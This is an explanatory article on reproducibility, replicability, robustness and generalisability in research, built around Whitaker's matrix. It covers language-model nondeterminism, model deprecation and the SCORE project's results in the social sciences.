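Belz and colleagues also examined 549 attempts to repeat a score, all from studies that tried to keep conditions the same. In 36 cases the attempt produced no score, for instance because the code did not work. Of the other 513 repeated scores, 77 matched the original exactly. They report this as 14.03%, which is the share of all 549 attempts; the share of the 513 is 15.0%. Where the scores differed, the repeated score was worse in 59.2% of cases. About three-fifths of the differences were larger than 1%, and about a quarter were larger than 5%.

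These numbers cover more than the "reproducible" cell, because some teams had to rebuild systems from incomplete descriptions. In one study in the review, a student worked with papers whose code and data were available, and 60 of 120 scores matched exactly. Another 26 attempts failed to run or exceeded the time limit. Access to the code and data seems to help a great deal, but it was far from enough.

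### Language models

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT add another source of variation, because they usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature on a realistic data-analysis task, with ten runs of each. Even at temperature zero, some runs led to different conclusions about the same research question.

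Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore propose a looser standard for the top left cell. Researchers should run the model repeatedly, and a repeat study should count as successful if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average. The margins may be narrow for simple labelling tasks. On one set of political advertisements, three runs of the Gemma 4 model scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144.

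Some machine learning researchers use three of Whitaker's four terms but swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability". They test "replicability" with the same data and model, "reproducibility" with the same model on new data, and "robustness" with the same data and a different model, version or prompt. Ten years after Whitaker drew her grid, readers still have to check which convention an author follows.

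How closely results must match matters as much as which of Whitaker's terms is applied. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers had three language models redo published analyses. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the original qualitative conclusion in 80% of studies, but its average estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect in only 24%. The other two models showed a similar gap.

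Whether a language model counts as part of the data or part of the analysis depends on how a study uses it. A model that labels speeches for a political scientist is an instrument, so changing it changes the analysis. The classification is less clear when the model is itself the subject. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes extracting the facts that a model holds about topics such as ancient Babylon. The researchers tested reproducibility with 30 runs with identical settings, and robustness by changing the starting entry, the prompt's language, the temperature or the model. But changing the model in such a study is closer to using new data than to using a new method, much like scanning a different group of teenagers in a brain-imaging study.

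### When a company changes or withdraws a model

Many researchers use models that run only on a company's computers, and the company can change the model or its hidden instructions without telling them. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on a task in materials science. A change to the service in November 2024 shifted one model's error by nearly half a unit within a day. A researcher who sent the same prompt to the same model name before and after the change would have unknowingly done two different analyses.

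A model's withdrawal is easier to notice but harder to work around. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 language-processing papers published since 2018 and found that 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, the providers had deprecated (marked for retirement) at least one version used in 71.6% of those papers, and had shut down at least one used in 34.3%. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies was no longer available. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so the true percentages are probably higher.

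According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several other models to shut down on 23 October. Some studies lose access to their models soon after measuring them. The measurements for *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) were finished on 11 June 2026, and by 17 August ten of the fifteen models named in the paper were unavailable.

Once a model is no longer available, nobody can rerun the full analysis to test whether the result is reproducible. Running the same prompts on its successor tests whether the result is robust. If the successor gives a different answer, the original result may have been wrong or the models may differ, and nobody can determine which without the original model.

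Researchers can limit the damage by saving every output, so that others can treat the old model's answers as data and rerun the statistics that followed. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learned in training) because researchers can keep an exact copy. Dong and colleagues propose a checklist that includes the exact version and a plan for checking the work after the model is retired. These measures suit most studies that use a model as an instrument, but they are less helpful to someone studying the newest closed model, who has to use whatever the company offers.

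### How far the checks support trust in a model

Each cell gives a different reason to trust a reported result. If an outsider reruns the evaluation and gets the published score, the score probably came from the stated code and data. If new code or another model gives a similar result, the finding does not depend on one team's programming or one company's product. Good performance on new data matters most to people who want to use the model on their own cases, but models often don't achieve it. When three studies tried the essay-grading system on other datasets or languages, performance dropped in all of them. Getting a similar result with both new code and new data is the hardest of the four tests to pass.

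Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that language models learn from overlapping collections of text and so share blind spots. Several models may therefore agree because they make the same mistake.

Semmelrock and colleagues describe a fault that could go undetected in all four checks. A model that predicts high blood pressure might include among its inputs whether a patient takes drugs for the condition. Such a model will score well when someone reruns it, and probably also with a different algorithm, with another hospital's records, and with both. But it is useless for finding people with undiagnosed high blood pressure.

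The same reasoning applies to safety and fairness. A model could miss more cancers in one ethnic group than in another in every cell of the matrix, even if its average accuracy holds up each time. Researchers would have to measure errors separately for each group to find the difference, and test directly for harmful behaviour to learn whether the model is safe. They could then use the matrix to check those measurements, but it does not specify which measurements to make.

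## Use in debates about research integrity, 2018–2026

In *Misaligned incentives in academia*, the abstract for an after-dinner talk at Goodenough College, Whitaker (2019) argued that reproducible research is necessary for people to trust scientific work. She asked researchers to share their data, analysis code and computational environment so that colleagues could verify the work and build on it.

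Whitaker's slides from a month earlier show how the matrix fits into that argument. She started with the Reinhart–Rogoff error. Under the heading "Explicitly replicating research is really hard", she then showed news reports about replication projects in psychology and cancer biology, including one that had shrunk from 50 papers to 18. The next slide read "Fraud is not our biggest problem", and the matrix followed.

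The slides contain no figures on fraud, but Schloss had made a fuller version of the argument in 2018, in response to a report from a 2015 meeting of the American Academy of Microbiology. The report attributed unreliable research to sloppy science, bias and misconduct. The participants called misconduct a relatively minor cause, yet all four of the report's case studies were about it. Schloss argued that most problems with reproducibility have none of these causes. He said that it is very difficult to describe a method clearly enough for someone else to follow, and that scientific culture does little to encourage it.

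One of his examples is from 2011, when the bioinformatician Philip Bourne challenged a workshop to reproduce his own group's analysis of drugs and the tuberculosis bacterium. The people who took up the challenge estimated that someone with basic skills would need at least 160 hours to work out what the group had done and another 120 to repeat it, a total of at least seven weeks of full-time work.

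The matrix also shows why rerunning code is a weak defence against fraud. Someone who invents a dataset can publish it with working scripts, and the result will be reproducible. It may well be robust too, since other methods would produce the same result from the invented data. Other researchers are most likely to discover the fraud by collecting new data.

### Seven barriers

In her first known slides with the matrix, Whitaker (2016) went straight from the completed grid to the heading "Barriers to reproducible research". By September 2019 she had seven on one slide:

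- It takes time.
- It requires additional skills.
- Researchers have to support additional users.
- Researchers who do it are held to higher standards than others.
- "Plead the 5th", after the American right not to give evidence against oneself.
- Promotion committees do not consider it.
- Publication bias favours novel findings.

The barriers clearly affect some of the four cells more than others, though Whitaker did not assign them to cells. Time and skills affect the "reproducible" cell first, because the original researchers have to prepare their data, code and environment before anyone can rerun the analysis. Her October abstract lists data management, library science, software development and continuous integration (automatically rerunning checks whenever the code changes), and she considered it unreasonable to expect all of these from one person.

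Researchers who share their data and code take on the work of supporting users. In *Publishing a reproducible paper*, Whitaker (2017) advised researchers to document their code clearly so that they would not have to answer lots of emails about it. A researcher who avoids this work by sharing nothing prevents others from checking whether a result is "reproducible" or "robust", since both checks need the original data. Withholding the code also makes it harder for others to apply the same analysis to new data.

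The fifth-amendment barrier is the fear that people might find mistakes in shared data. The Turing Way illustrates it with a cartoon from Whitaker's 2017 keynote, which shows a worried woman thinking this. The complaint about higher standards is closely related, because critics can examine shared code line by line but cannot examine the code of a colleague who shares nothing. Sharing also lets strangers try other methods on the data, and if two defensible methods give different results, the original author can seem to have made a mistake.

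Promotion and novelty matter more to the researchers who would check others' work. A laboratory that repeats someone else's study on new participants pays for a whole study and at best confirms the original finding. Journals that want novelty have little reason to publish that, so these incentives probably discourage work in the "replicable" cell most. A study with new data and a new method may do better, because its authors can present it as original research. Schloss likewise complained that scientists, editors and funders generally lack the will or the ability to confirm earlier findings in new populations.

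Whitaker proposed modest remedies, telling her October audience that "Every Little Helps". In her September slides, she passed on advice from her colleague Louise Bowler to add a test before changing any code, especially when tidying it up for release. The slides also described a program by Imanol Pérez Arribas and colleagues that sorts patients' mood records into healthy, bipolar and borderline personality disorder. The patients had not consented to data sharing, so the team released synthetic records instead. Outsiders cannot use these to confirm the published accuracy, but they can learn to run the program and then try it on other patients, which tests whether the result is replicable.

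### Microbiomes, metadata and particle physics

Schloss studies microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as the human gut. He credited the grid to Whitaker and described his version as a generalisation of one she had used for computational analyses. He replaced "data" with "experimental system", such as a group of patients or a strain of mice, and "analysis" with "methods", which can include laboratory work. Sequencing a different stretch of bacterial DNA from the same stool samples would test robustness on his grid, but it is harder to place on Whitaker's because the new sequences are also new data.

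He applied the grid to a 2008 finding that obese people have less diverse gut bacteria and a smaller proportion of a group called Bacteroidetes. His laboratory got the same result from the original data, so he called it reproducible. The original team had also supported the link with several kinds of sequencing, so he called it robust within that cohort. But when his laboratory applied the same methods to nine other cohorts, the finding did not replicate.

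The 2008 result could still be correct despite that failure. None of the ten cohorts, including the original, was large enough to detect a 10% difference in diversity reliably. The studies may also have differed in their populations and in how they collected data. Schloss concluded that the finding was "not generalizable to other cohorts", although in his own grid a failure with the same methods and new cohorts belongs under "replicability".

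Another of his examples shows how a method can change unintentionally. The Human Microbiome Project recruited 150 people in Houston and 150 in St Louis and used the same written procedures for both groups, but a different centre extracted the DNA in each city. City had a larger effect than any other variable. Nobody could tell whether this was because of differences between the people or between the laboratories, so it is unclear whether the comparison kept the methods the same.

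Jeremy Leipzig and colleagues use the grid in *The role of metadata in reproducible computational research*, where they call it "Whitaker's matrix". Metadata are structured descriptions of data and methods, such as an instrument's settings or a program's version. The paper keeps all four cells and adds two terms. "Narrow-sense" reproducibility means using the same data and code, and "broad-sense" reproducibility covers replicability and robustness.

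Leipzig and colleagues use the distinction to support their main argument, that research needs standard metadata at every stage, from the raw data to the published paper. Existing tools can already package an analysis so that a third party can run it with little effort, which is enough for reproducibility in the narrow sense. But someone who wants to substitute similar data or a comparable program has to know what the originals were and how they worked, and a runnable package may not include that information. The paper's figure labels the rows "Analysis", but its text describes swapping the code, so it does not settle the ambiguity between Whitaker's two row labels.

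The TELOS Collaboration, a group of theoretical physicists who simulate particles and forces on a grid of points in space and time, wrote the terms "reproducible", "replicable" and "robust" into its working rules. In this field, "different data" usually means running the simulation again, and the computer time behind a publication can cost hundreds of thousands of pounds. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* therefore requires every peer-reviewed article with new data to come with a data release and to list the software used, with versions. The collaboration considers reproducibility the simplest of the three properties to achieve, but describes work without it as "of limited value".

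### SCORE's three tests

These adopters used the terms to plan or describe research. The largest attempt to measure similar properties across many published papers is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme on the social and behavioural sciences that began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency. It involved 865 researchers and sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The center, a nonprofit that coordinated much of the work, gave these definitions in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025):

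- Reproducibility: the same question, the same data and the same analysis.
- Robustness: the same question and data, with justifiable alternative analyses.
- Replicability: the same question, with independent data.

The center uses "repeatability" as an umbrella term for all three. It says it adopted and refined "emerging standards" but does not credit them to any one person. *A Brief Glossary of Terms about Repeatability* (Nosek and colleagues, 2025) similarly refers to "emerging norms".

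The first two definitions match Whitaker's closely, except that "justifiable" excludes plain mistakes such as Reinhart and Rogoff's missing countries. The third does not require the same analysis, so it could cover both "replicable" and "generalisable" research in Whitaker's matrix. SCORE has no separate term for "generalisable".

The three main papers appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

| Test | What the researchers checked | Criterion | Share that passed |
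| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducibility | 143 papers | Every statistic matches | 53.6% of papers |
| Reproducibility | 143 papers | At least an approximate match | 73.5% of papers |
| Robustness | 396 reanalyses with a comparable effect size | Effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | 34% of reanalyses |
| Robustness | 504 reanalyses of 100 papers | Same conclusion | 74% of reanalyses |
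| Robustness | 100 claims, one per paper | Every analyst reaches the same conclusion | 34% of claims |
| Replicability | 164 papers | Statistically significant, with the original pattern | 49.3% of papers |
| Replicability | 274 claims from those papers | Statistically significant, with the original pattern | 55.1% of claims |

In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) started with 600 papers, but only 144 had available data. For another 38, the team could rebuild the dataset from its underlying sources. They counted a result as an approximate match if the effect was within 15% of the published one, or the p-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) was within 0.05. When a paper had several claims, each counted as a fraction of the paper.

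When authors shared their data and code, 91% of papers were at least approximately reproducible, compared with 38% when the team had to rebuild the dataset. Some of that gap may exist because careful researchers are more willing to share. A rebuilt dataset may also differ from the original, and a failure to match the results would then not strictly be a failure of reproducibility.

Miske and colleagues point to coding mistakes, transcription errors and poor record keeping, many of them unintentional, as causes. This fits Whitaker's view of fraud, although they did not measure how common fraud was. Papers from journals that required data sharing were more reproducible, which gives some support to rules like those at machine-learning conferences.

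Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) tested robustness in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* by giving each of 100 claims, with its original data, to at least five analysts. The analysts could read the original paper but were told to use their own judgement. Agreement with the original depended heavily on how it was measured. About a third of the new effect sizes were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% were within 0.2, while 74% of reanalyses led to the same conclusion. Almost all the rest found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

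The type of study seemed to matter more than the analysts' competence. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments, but for less than a third of the observational studies, where researchers typically have more choices about which variables to include and how. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly were no closer to the original results, and peer reviewers' ratings did not suggest that poor statistics explained the differences.

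**Replicability.** In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues tested claims on newly collected data or on existing data that the original studies had not used. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small samples are a poor explanation for the failed replications, because the typical replication had more than a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

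Some decline was inevitable because the team tested only positive results, and results that pass a threshold are more likely to have been helped by chance. Journals select results in a similar way. Tyner and colleagues estimated from a subsample of 200 papers that 89.6% of all reported results were statistically significant.

Researchers running replications also had to decide what counts as the same study. If a 2009 study had shown Americans material about President Obama, a replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama or about leaders in general.

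### Why the rates do not form a ranking

In the table, whether social science looks better at reproducibility than at replicability depends on the criteria used. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success to their replications and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. The highest came from pooling the old and new evidence, which favours the original claim because the pooled evidence includes the data that first supported it. By that measure, replicability (74.8%) is slightly higher than approximate reproducibility (73.5%) and far higher than robustness by the strict effect-size test (34%).

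The samples differ too. The reproducibility team could test only papers with available data. Of all 600 papers, it reproduced about 105 (17.5%) at least approximately, and most of the others were never tested. The robustness study also needed data, and it excluded papers that had already failed a reproducibility check, which probably made its results look better. The replication teams did not need the original data, but they could attempt only feasible studies that interested someone with the right expertise.

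A better comparison would apply all the tests to the same papers. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2026), Abatayo and colleagues compared results across SCORE and found correlations of only 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three measures. They warn that the correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate because of the papers excluded from the robustness study. Economics had nearly the highest estimated reproducibility of any field (0.70) but the lowest replicability (0.43). Education had the lowest reproducibility (0.25) and the highest replicability (0.63), though its estimates are very uncertain.

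Weak correlations could mean that the checks detect different kinds of error, as the matrix implies, or that each check is a noisy measure of the same underlying quality. Noise is a plausible explanation because many of these papers had only one replication attempt.

SCORE was originally meant to find a cheaper way of judging research, by having people and machines predict which claims would replicate. The best measures for two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time. None of the three automated systems was consistently effective.

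Aczel and colleagues suggest combining replication with reanalysis. If one method of analysis supports a claim in the original data and another does not, researchers could apply both to several new datasets. If the first method consistently supports the claim and the second consistently does not, the choice of method matters in a way that a theory ought to explain. If the methods disagree at random from one dataset to the next, chance is a more likely explanation. This design would fill all four cells of Whitaker's matrix, including "generalisable", which SCORE did not test separately.
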